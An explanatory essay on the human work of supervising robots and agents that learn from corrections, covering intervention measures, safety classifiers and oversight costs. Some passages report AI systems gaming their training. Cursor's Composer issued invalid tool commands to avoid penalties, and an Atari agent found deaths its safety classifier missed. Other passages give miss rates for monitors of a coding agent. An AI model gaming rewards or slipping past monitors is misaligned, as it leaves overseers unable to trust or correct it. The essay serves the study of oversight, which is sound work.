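# The human work of supervising systems that learn from their mistakes

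## What does supervising a learning system involve, and how is the burden measured?

Developers deploy some autonomous systems before they are reliable. A warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a program that writes software may at first make mistakes that a person has to catch. In error-driven improvement, developers use these mistakes and people's corrections to retrain or adjust the system. The supervisor is the person who watches or checks the system and can stop, correct or overrule it.

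The supervisor of a learning system has to keep its mistakes from doing harm while also supplying material for its later training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, assigns these two jobs to different layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides a single output before it does damage. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system. Learning from errors connects the layers, because real-time overrides become training data for systemic oversight.

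A warehouse robot arm might make 1,000 picks a day, each taking about 20 seconds. At first it botches 10% of them, or 100 a day. After some retraining on corrected mistakes, the error rate falls to 1%, or ten a day, and later to 0.1%, or one a day. Whether the supervisor's work also shrinks a hundredfold depends on the measure used. One can count how often the supervisor steps in, how much work people do in total, or how many mistakes get past them, and any of these can fall without the others falling.

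### The correction loop

The arm's policy is the learned rule that turns camera images and joint readings into the next movement. Suppose it sends the gripper towards the neck of a bottle, and the gripper slides off twice. The supervisor notices, takes the controls, steers the gripper lower, lifts the bottle and hands control back. The system stores the camera recordings and the supervisor's actions. Engineers add these to the training data, retrain the policy, test it and load it onto the arm, which goes back to picking and makes somewhat different mistakes.

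Gaube and colleagues treat noticing problems as signal detection, which means picking signs of trouble out of a stream of mostly normal behaviour. The signs have to be available, and the supervisor has to spot them and interpret them correctly. For example, if no camera shows the far side of the gripper, the supervisor can't spot a problem there, however closely they watch.

An intervention is an occasion on which the supervisor blocks an action or takes over control. Simulated supervisors in robotics research often step in as soon as the robot makes a bad move, but real ones seem to give it time to recover. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through 24 training runs on three handling tasks, and a separately trained policy scored each action. When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times,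 but its progress had stalled or gone backwards just before. The corrections scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations. This was a small pilot, conducted only in simulation.

The system has to store a record of who was in control at each moment, because an attempt rescued by a person mixes good and bad behaviour. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from experience, describes a grasp that starts to slip before a person completes the lift. If training credits the final success to the whole attempt, it reinforces the slip. In the robot system described in *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), the operator takes over by touching a replica of the robot's arm, and the software labels every frame as part of an original demonstration, an active correction, the 15 frames before a correction, or autonomous action.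 The main method trains only on the original demonstrations and active corrections.

*Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), separates two steps in redeployment. A new policy must pass tests before it is released, then further compatibility checks before it is activated on a particular robot. Two arms in the same warehouse may therefore be running different versions at the same time.

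### Why corrections teach more than demonstrations

Even thousands of good picks, shown to the arm before it starts, contain only the situations that a competent person gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out this problem and the method from which today's correction loops derive.

If a policy trained on demonstrations errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps, the chance that it makes a first mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and it may get every remaining step wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach Tε × T, or T²ε. For a pick of 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 2.5 mistakes per pick, compared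 with 0.05 if errors didn't compound.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), begins by training a policy on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the policy acts, the expert states the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the algorithm adds those answers to the dataset and retrains on all of it. The extra cost is now at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. When an expert can recover within a few steps, as after a missed bottle, u is small and mistakes grow in line with the length of the task. When recovery is impossible, as after a smashed bottle, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

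Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained on its play often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the training data. DAgger collected data from those positions, and Mario eventually got unstuck.

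DAgger requires the expert to give an answer at every step, about 1,000 times per lap in the racing game. In a later, human-gated variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the system and decides when to intervene, and only the stretches under human control become new training data. This saves a great deal of labelling, but someone has to keep watching.

The recent evidence for corrections is strong. Ai and colleagues started with policies that succeeded on an average of 25.6% of attempts across eight tasks. Adding 100 demonstrations per task raised the average by 32.7 points, while using 100 supervised attempts instead, with corrections and retraining in four rounds of 25, raised it by 68.3 points. On one simulated task, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%. Retraining between rounds seems to account for part of the gain from corrections. On the two simulated tasks where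 the team checked this, four rounds beat a single batch of 100 by 3.6 and 10.0 points, because later corrections could address the mistakes that the updated policy still made.

However, this comparison matches the number of attempts, not the amount of human time. With a real robot, a person is busy throughout both a demonstration, where they steer the whole time, and a supervised attempt, where they watch and occasionally steer.

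### How soon a correction takes effect

Systems differ in how soon a correction changes their behavior, and this affects the work of supervising them. In the Q-OIL experiments, the robot trains continuously while the person supervises, so a correction can alter the policy by the next trial. Other systems improve only through new releases. If engineers retrain the warehouse arm once a month, a supervisor facing ten mistakes a day will deal with about 300 before any of the corrections makes a difference, and many of those may be repeats of the same mistake with the slipping bottle.

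A system can also mix the two. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can save a record or a skill in memory for later use while its trained parameters stay the same. The arm might store a note to grip this bottle lower, but its policy wouldn't change until the next release.

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, is somewhere in the middle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it updates Composer, its coding model. The company pools users' reactions to the model's work, converts them into scores, adjusts the model to raise them, tests the result for regressions and ships it if it passes, as often as every five hours. A programmer who rejects a bad edit in the morning may therefore have a different model by the evening. But her reaction is one of a very large number, and the update isn't guaranteed to fix the mistake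 she saw.

Fast loops can also teach a model the wrong lesson, and at Cursor people had to supervise the loop as well as the model. Cursor's training pipeline at first discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because discarded cases carried no penalty, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers monitoring the system saw that this could reduce the rate of editing and changed the scoring. An individual user probably could not have diagnosed either problem.

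### Four kinds of effort

The most obvious part of the burden is watching time, the time a person spends monitoring the arm while it acts on its own, whether or not they intervene. Watching a thousand picks takes about five and a half hours, whether the arm makes 100 mistakes or one.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three further kinds of effort. Control effort is taking over and steering. Learning effort is providing the demonstrations, corrections and labels from which the system learns. Assurance effort is auditing, testing, approving changes and maintaining automatic checks. They separate the three because control effort may fall as learning or assurance effort rises, so takeovers can become rarer while total oversight grows.

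This argument is about how to count the work, and it is not evidence that total work rises, though it could. Suppose each takeover of the warehouse arm lasts a minute. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% then reduces the supervisor's time in control from 100 minutes a day to 10. But suppose the company now trusts the arm with more valuable stock and has someone review recordings of 100 picks a day at a minute each, while an engineer spends half an hour approving each night's new policy. Takeovers have fallen by 90%, but the work other than watching has risen from 100 minutes a day to 140. The supervisor on the warehouse floor may truthfully report an easier job, because other people do the new work.

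A single intervention can also count in several ways. It prevents harm and supplies a training example, and if interventions are rare, that may later serve as evidence that the arm can be left unsupervised. Luo and colleagues therefore want these roles recorded separately.

### What the common measures capture

Most studies report an intervention rate, the share of steps, tasks or time in which the supervisor intervenes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of time steps with an intervention under way, averaged over attempts, and counts the robot's own stops and requests for help as interventions. *Easy-IIL* (2026) divides human actions by all actions in the dataset. *Habilis-β* (2026) has a robot repeat a task, typically for an hour, and counts an intervention each time the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run. If each takeover lasts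 one minute, an arm that needs help on 1% of its picks has an intervention rate of 1% by picks, about 3% by time, and a little under two an hour. All three figures are correct, so Gao and colleagues ask studies to state the denominator and to report resets and assisted successes separately.

Even when the unit is stated, the rate depends on the supervisor as well as the system. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened at obvious signs, such as a stopped robot, whereas experts waited longer and intervened when they saw inefficiency or failure. One participant gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. In a study by Ai and colleagues, three operators supervised the same mug-hanging task, and two of them were in control for about 16% of the first round and the third for about 35%. A rate of zero can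 mean that the robot made no mistakes or that the supervisor stopped watching.

Hours of work are a better guide to the total, but only if somebody counts all of them, and often nobody does. Ai and colleagues report falls in how often operators took over, for what share of the run and for how long, but they note that operators kept supervising in between and that total operator time has yet to be measured. Luo and colleagues cite a system whose count of 300 practice attempts per condition leaves out calibration, evaluation, resets and interventions. Gao and colleagues observe that leaving out human effort makes a robot look more autonomous than it is. Even a complete count treats an hour of quiet watching the same as an hour of delicate steering.

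Researchers use questionnaires to try to measure that difference. The standard one is the NASA-TLX, on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. *Easy-IIL* uses a common simplified form, which averages the six ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average can hide changes that offset each other. If better software cuts physical demand from 60 to 30 but the strain of staying alert raises mental demand from 30 to 60, the score stays the same. The score also doesn't show whether supervisors did the job well, because they rate their own performance and can't account for mistakes they didn't notice.

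Errors caught are the measure closest to the purpose of supervision, and the hardest to count. Someone else has to find the escaped errors, those the supervisor does not catch in time, by auditing recordings or waiting for customers to complain. False alarms should be counted too, because taking over a pick that would have succeeded takes effort and can introduce a new mistake. The result also depends on whether one measures the share of mistakes caught or the number that escape. If the supervisor catches 95 of the arm's 100 daily mistakes, five escape. If the arm later makes ten and the supervisor catches eight, only two escape, but the share caught has dropped from 95% to 80%. Someone tracking only complaints would see improvement and could miss complacency, the habit of checking a system less than its remaining errors warrant.

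## Why can each mistake cost more watching as the system improves?

When the warehouse arm botches 10% of its picks, its supervisor sees a mistake about every three minutes. When it botches 0.1%, the supervisor has to watch for five and a half hours to see one. The lower error rate is good for the warehouse, but it means engineers need more hours of watching to collect enough mistakes to train an automatic check that could take over the supervisor's watching.

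In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with programs that play Atari games and calculated how much human time it took. The programs are primitive by today's standards, but the calculation still holds up.

### A person first, then a classifier

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives rewards and penalties for its actions and shifts towards those that earned more. It has to do something terrible, usually many times, before it learns not to. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, which they defined as an action that the supervisor finds unacceptable even at the start of training. For a self-driving car, hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe, while driving too slowly would be an acceptable mistake during training.

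In their scheme, a person sees the state of the game and the action the agent is about to take. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The software stores every observation, along with whether the person blocked the action. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier to predict which actions the person would block. They choose a cautious threshold, accepting some needless blocks to miss no catastrophes. The classifier then takes over, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed with nobody watching.

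An Atari character's death does no real harm, so the team chose events in each game to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, a chase game, it must not lose a life on the first level. A supervisor can prevent all three at the last moment without being good at the games. Two of the authors supervised, with the games slowed down.

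Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so a team could collect the labels once and reuse them. In Road Runner, some deaths still occurred, but the rate fell fifty-fold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

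A short version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) reports that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and estimates that watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At that rate of 10,000 frames an hour, it would have taken 500 hours, but the two figures agree if four frames count as one step, as the agent's settings suggest. On either figure, the classifier saved people more than 95% of the watching.

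The Road Runner result came from a second attempt. With the first classifier, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In the game, a well-timed death lets the agent replay part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. Training therefore rewarded any way of dying that the classifier failed to recognise. Long after the human had stopped supervising, the agent found one in a part of the screen that looked unlike the usual scenes.

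The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames, then retrained the classifier. The death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Those 20 minutes probably achieved more than most 20-minute stretches of the original 4.5 hours.

### Why a trained agent still needs a guard

The researchers tested whether the penalties would eventually make the classifier unnecessary. They trained comparison agents that still received penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents learned to avoid catastrophes most of the time, but they never stopped causing them entirely.

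In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids an action, its new experience no longer contains that action. Further training gradually overwrites what the network had learned about the penalty, and eventually the agent tries the action again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already reported that agents periodically returned to catastrophic states, even on toy problems.

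To test whether the Pong agent's relapses might instead have come from choosing its actions partly at random, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe with the classifier still in place to stop it. Under normal conditions it made 0.012 attempts per game, or about one in every 80 games. The rate rose to 0.079 when they removed the randomness but let the agent keep learning. It fell to 0.003 when they kept the randomness but switched off learning, and to zero when they switched off both. While learning continued, the probability that the agent gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game.

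So an agent that keeps learning may need a guard indefinitely, even if the guard almost never has to act. The classifier can serve as the guard because the researchers stop training it, so it doesn't forget what it has learned. The warehouse arm doesn't forget between releases either, because its policy is frozen, but it could forget when it is next retrained.

Forgetting has remained a problem since 2017. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning tasks in sequence among the major unsolved problems of machine learning and describes forgetting as a significant barrier. There are partial remedies. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) stored dangerous experiences separately and drew on them as often as on safe ones, so that the few dangerous examples didn't get lost among the rest. They credit this with reducing catastrophes even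 on tasks where blocking at the last moment often failed.

### The price of an example

How long must a person watch before the classifier can take over? Let t be the average time it takes to label one observation, and N the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs to see. The person can't label only the catastrophes, because they arrive mixed in with safe observations. Let ρ be the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe. The person then labels ρ × N observations, and the total time is

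C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the supervisor spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and a catastrophe came up once in 166 observations, so each example of a catastrophe took a little over two minutes of watching. The classifier needed 120 examples, which brought the total to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

However, this agent was a beginner that kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game. Collecting the same 120 examples, just to teach a classifier that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen, would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. In eight-hour shifts, that is 333 working days, with each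 example taking 22 hours.

The arithmetic is the same for the warehouse arm, with its 20-second picks, if we assume that an automatic check needs 120 botched picks to learn from:

| Error rate | Picks per mistake | Watching per mistake | Watching for 120 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 33 minutes | 67 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 667 hours |

Each example now takes more watching, which raises the cost of replacing the supervisor, even though the supervisor's day hasn't become longer.

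Saunders and colleagues point out that a safety classifier can take more human work to train when the agent learns faster. Engineers generally want agents that learn from few mistakes, but an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes may stop causing them before the classifier has seen enough examples.

Something like this happened in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen. After the supervisor had blocked it from shooting the leftmost barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it risked no penalty, and for many games it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to collect examples of the agent shooting those two. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

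But fast learning can also save supervision time, because mistakes are sometimes rare when an agent is too weak to reach the places where they happen. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can fall off ledges in many rooms. The agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch this. A faster learner would shorten that time, so whether fast learning helps overall depends on why the mistakes are rare.

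### Getting mistakes without waiting for them

The figure of 110 days depends on the person looking at every observation and waiting for the agent to make mistakes on its own. A developer may be able to change these two conditions.

Most of the remedies Saunders and colleagues propose target one term of the formula. People can't get t much below a tenth of a second, so the room for improvement is in N and ρ. A better classifier would need fewer examples, especially if the supervisor also explained why an action was dangerous, although explaining would raise t. An agent that sought out dangerous situations early on would lower ρ. An agent that learned how its world works by exploring the safe parts might predict a catastrophe without ever attempting one, much as chemists can avoid a dangerous substance before anyone has been exposed to it.

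They also suggest letting the supervisor take a break while the agent is far from danger, and calling them back when it reaches unfamiliar territory. This only works if the classifier that calls them back never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe, which is a lot to require. Saunders says in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that without such a classifier a person may have to watch the whole time, and that it would be better to train it before the agent starts.

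Xu and colleagues deliberately made mistakes more frequent. They supervised simulated agents, including a sliding puck, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged walker, that had to avoid obstacles or stay within boundaries. During the supervised phase, they hid the penalty for catastrophes so that the agents wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon, and they started some attempts right beside the danger. Labelling took about 0.1 seconds per observation. The supervised phase lasted about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the walker, which implies roughly 108,000 and 180,000 labels respectively. That is five to nine times as many as in Pong for a similar amount of human time.

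Part of this gain came from making the supervisor's judgement trivial. The supervisor labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe and didn't have to work out when a sliding puck would need to start braking. The software worked that out by simulating up to ten steps ahead and applying the classifier to the results. Hiding the penalty effectively keeps the agent incompetent until the supervisor has finished. That does no harm in a simulation, but with a real robot, somebody has to stop every extra attempt in time.

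Earlier versions of the agent are another source of mistakes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. They trained a network to predict falls, using records from earlier versions that fell more often, and used its predictions to pick difficult starting positions. In the median case, they then found a fall within 33 attempts. For a simulated car, they found a crash within 5 attempts instead of 1,000. They wanted to test the agents rather than train a classifier to guard them, but the same method would bring down ρ.

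This is a reason to keep the recordings from the warehouse arm's first bad weeks. But the method works only if the improved system fails in much the same way as the old one. It may not, as in the late Road Runner failure, where the agent found a way of dying that the early examples had not prepared the classifier for.

Researchers can also simulate the mistakes. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, paid 20 contractors to explore a virtual arena with a cliff edge while trying not to fall off. A network trained on 160 hours of this exploration learned to predict what a player would see after any sequence of moves. It then generated short clips of events that had never happened, and contractors spent ten hours rating them moment by moment, with negative scores near the edge. This method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary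 reinforcement learning, and most of the rest were the contractors' slips while exploring.

Nobody had to wait for a mistake here, and judging danger took only ten hours. But learning took 170 hours of effort in total, nearly 40 times what the Pong supervisors spent, though the task was harder. People did most of that work before the agent made its first move. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a related idea to robots, whose policies practise inside a learned video model instead of exploring dangers in the real world.

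### How recent systems change the estimate

The biggest change since 2017 may be that training runs have become short. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, in 29 to 131 minutes each. Each run took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, whereas the Road Runner agent's late failure appeared only after 16 million frames. Watching all of a two-hour run takes about two hours, plus time for resets and pauses, so the formula gives a small total.

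The arm also needed much less human steering. A person controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average, compared with 54.03% under an older method that leaves all corrections to the operator. Some form of intervention was still under way during 56% of steps, but software carried out nearly all of it, either by guiding the arm back to a successful demonstration or by running a prepared sequence of movements. A person could override the system throughout. Lin and colleagues count the steps under human control, not the time someone spent ready to take over, so control effort clearly fell, but watching time may not have.

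These robots also still make mistakes often enough that people can find them with little watching. After training, the arm succeeded on 89.67% of attempts, so it failed about one in ten. The 110-day figure is for an agent that attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations, and short training runs do little to reduce the watching needed to find mistakes that rare.

An earlier version of the system suggests which interventions software can take over. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% by having software step in whenever progress stalled. They conclude that the main burden on people in this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophe. They still want people on hand for rare or unsafe failures. If they are right, automation takes over the frequent interventions and leaves people with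 the ones they must wait longest for.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the need for constant human supervision as a bottleneck, because fatigue and expense limit how long training can continue. It presents a system meant to work without a supervisor. When Lin and colleagues ran that system on their five tasks, a person still had to control 14.29% of steps.

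Saunders and colleagues had to train their classifier from scratch on examples, whereas a modern language model can apply instructions written in plain English. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier of this kind, which replaces the person who would otherwise approve the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Because it follows written rules about what to block, it can start work without a long record of interventions.

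But Anthropic still had few of these rare mistakes to test the classifier on. It used 10,000 ordinary actions to check for false alarms, but had only 52 real dangerous ones. The classifier missed 17% of those, about nine, and in a sample this small one more miss would have raised the figure by about two percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor catches every catastrophe. If they notice only half, each labelled example takes twice as much watching, and the other half go into the training data marked as safe. Two researchers supervising a game of Pong would probably catch more than half, but people checking software sometimes catch far fewer. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among routine requests for approval. At that rate, the 110 days would become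 more than two years, and the classifier would learn from about six catastrophes labelled safe for every one labelled correctly.

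## Does learning from corrections reduce the supervisor's work?

The Atari researchers used a person's interventions to train a separate guard. Corrections can also train the robot's own policy, so that it makes fewer mistakes. In human-gated systems like these, a person still watches the robot throughout, but it seems clear that they have less to do if the robot needs help less often.

Experiments show that people steer the robot less per attempt as it learns. There is much less evidence that they spend less time supervising, and the usual way of measuring the supervisor's workload makes it easy to confuse the two.

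### Three rounds with Sirius

Sirius, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, trains a robot arm while the arm does its job. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) tested it on four tasks. The two simulated tasks were fitting a square nut onto a column, and inserting a hook into a tiny hole and then hanging a wrench on it. The two tasks for a real arm were placing two gears on their shafts, and opening a drawer, putting a coffee pod in its holder and closing the drawer.

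The team trained a first policy for each task on 30 to 80 human demonstrations. The robot then worked while an operator watched, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in any direction. With this help, every attempt succeeded. The team retrained the policy on all the data collected so far and repeated the cycle for three rounds.

Most of that data showed the robot acting alone. Training the policy to copy all of it equally would have given the corrections little influence and taught the policy the mistakes that had made them necessary. So Liu and colleagues gave corrections half of the total weight in training, however rare they were. If corrections make up 5% of the recorded steps, each of those steps counts ten times as much as it would under equal weighting. Demonstrations kept the same share they had in the data, and the robot's own actions made up the rest.

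The software gave no weight to the last 15 actions before each takeover, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot made about 15 actions in that time. Tests on the two simulated tasks supported these choices. Performance peaked when corrections had half the weight, and removing the special treatment of any group made the policy worse.

After three rounds, the policies on their own outperformed those from the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The share of steps under human control fell from round to round, and fell further than under an earlier method that also gives corrections extra weight but keeps the moments before them. On the nut task, interventions became rarer and shorter. In ten consecutive attempts at the gear task, the operator had to help a great deal at the start and very little by the third round.

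### Why the share can fall while the hours grow

Each round ended when there were a third as many correction steps as steps in the original demonstrations. In the longer journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted every method to learn from the same amount of human correction, which over three rounds would equal the amount of demonstration.

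That makes for a fair comparison of learning methods, but it fixes the amount of steering per round in advance. A better robot takes longer to use up the quota, so the round gets longer and the share falls. Suppose the quota is 3,000 steps, and the robot makes 7.5 actions a second, the pace implied by 15 actions in two seconds:

| | Total steps | Correction steps | Share | Time on duty | Time steering |
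|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Later round, same quota | 60,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Later shift, same length as the first | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 22 minutes | 1 minute |

The second and third rows have the same intervention rate. In the second row, the operator steers for exactly as long as before but is on duty six times as long.

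Sirius's totals suggest that an operator can spend far more time watching than steering. By the third round, the nut task had accumulated more than 3,000 attempts, starting from 50 demonstrations, and the wrench task more than 1,600, starting from 80. On the nut task, the quota meant that the corrections totaled about as many steps as the 50 demonstrations. The operator therefore steered for the length of roughly 50 attempts while watching around 3,000. If an attempt took about 186 steps, the average in a later study of the same task, the operator was on duty for some 20 hours and steered for a little over 20 minutes.

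But the robot in Sirius was completing tasks all this time, and in the example the longer round also produces roughly six times as much finished work. If a warehouse needs 1,000 picks a day however good its robot arm is, the third row applies, and steering falls by five-sixths. The person's time on duty doesn't fall in either case. It falls only if somebody decides that the person may look away, and the intervention rate alone doesn't justify that decision.

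The Atari classifier had the same problem. As mistakes became rarer, a person had to watch for longer to collect each example of one. Here the examples are corrections for the policy itself.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their system requires constant monitoring. They call their measure of workload simplistic, and in the journal version they say a fuller study could use the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Researchers have largely kept the simple measure. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a robot on five real tasks, still defines the intervention rate as the average share of human-controlled steps in an attempt, and Lin and colleagues also count only those steps.

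Another limit was that only one person supervised each task. For the journal version, Liu and colleagues recruited 12 university students, each of whom gave 50 demonstrations of the nut task and then supervised 150 attempts. On average they controlled 32% of the steps, but individuals ranged from 19% to 57%. They intervened about two to five times per attempt. Policies trained on one person's data succeeded between 44.8% and 72.7% of the time.

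This study covered a single round, so it can't show how workload changes as the robot learns. But like the mug-hanging comparison, it shows how much the intervention rate depends on the operator. If one operator's rate falls from 40% to 20%, the robot may have improved, or the operator may have become more patient. Liu and colleagues interpret rarer and shorter interventions as a sign of trust, which could grow faster than the robot's reliability.

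Sirius also tested each policy without human help, with 100 attempts per saved version in simulation and 32 attempts with the most promising version on the real arm. Success rates rose over the rounds, so the robot did improve, but some of the fall in human control could still have come from the operator.

### Finishing the training sooner

Sirius needs a supervisor for as long as the robot works. The supervisor's total work may be much smaller if training ends and the robot can then work alone. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robots quickly enough to make this plausible.

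The HIL-SERL system learns from human corrections and also applies reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling an IKEA shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The finished HIL-SERL policies succeeded in every test attempt, whereas imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data succeeded in 49.7% on average. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6.

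In HIL-SERL, a person supervised the robot throughout training. Operators intervened often at first and less as the policy improved, but the procedure also requires them to reduce their interventions gradually. Luo and colleagues had found that the policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. The intervention rate therefore falls partly because operators are following instructions and partly because the policy is learning.

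An intervention rate leaves out other work. Before training starts, someone records 20 to 30 demonstrations and spends about five minutes collecting examples for a classifier that recognises success. They may have to collect more if the classifier makes mistakes. During training, people reset some tasks by hand, and on several they periodically return a part to its fixture so that the robot can grasp it again.

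A couple of hours of supervision is very little if the robot can then be left alone. It is a big improvement on watching thousands of attempts. The improvement comes from ending supervision sooner, and each supervised hour still requires someone's attention.

### When a rescue teaches the wrong lesson

Reinforcement learning makes good use of the robot's own attempts, but it can reward a mistake that a person had to fix. Suppose a robot jams a coffee cup against the rim of a tight holder, and the operator takes over, straightens the cup and pushes it in. The attempt counts as a success, so the training can reward the jam along with the steps that fixed it.

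To work out which actions earned the reward, systems like HIL-SERL use a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will lead to. It learns to value an action by adding any immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows, with the latter slightly reduced because that reward comes later. Suppose success is worth 1, each stage of delay reduces the value by 5%, and the rescue takes three stages. The critic's estimate for the robot's bad move is then 0.95³, or about 0.86. Jamming the cup scores almost as high as placing it properly, because in the recorded data a jammed cup tends to end up in the holder.

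Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates the value of the robot's actions and training can become unstable. Operators who are there to prevent failures therefore also have to consider whether completing the task for the robot will interfere with its learning.

*TORL-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several research institutions in Beijing, handles the problem in software. Its robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and acts in short sequences of movements. The software records whether the policy or a person controlled each step, and sets a marker, m, to 1 when a sequence mostly under the robot's control comes just before one mostly under human control. Otherwise m is 0. A second critic then learns from this target, given here without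 the term that ends an attempt:

target = reward − c × m + (1 − m) × (discounted value of what follows)

When m is 1, the last term disappears, so the robot's sequence gets no credit for the rescue. The formula also subtracts a penalty, c. If c is 0.5, the jammed cup is now worth −0.5 instead of 0.86. As the critic works backwards, it can pass part of that penalty to earlier sequences, which helps if the real mistake happened before the operator reacted.

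Only the credit for the robot's move before the rescue changes. The ordinary critic is still used alongside the new one, and the policy still learns to imitate what the person did during the rescue.

The team tested the system on placing a cup, closing a latch and handling an egg. The robot completed all three in a row in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for a similar method without the second critic and 12 for the general-purpose model the system started from. But the system also differed from the similar method in other ways. When the team removed either the second critic or the touch information used in this stage of training, the robot succeeded two to four fewer times in 30 on each task. Differences that small could be due to chance, although the second critic also sped up early learning on the latch task.

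The method assumes that people take over because the robot is about to fail. If an impatient operator interrupts a good attempt, the method wrongly penalizes the robot. In the simulated handling experiments in *Q-OIL*, people stepped in after progress had stalled, which suggests that the assumption will often be roughly right. But the method may still penalize an action that was no worse than usual.

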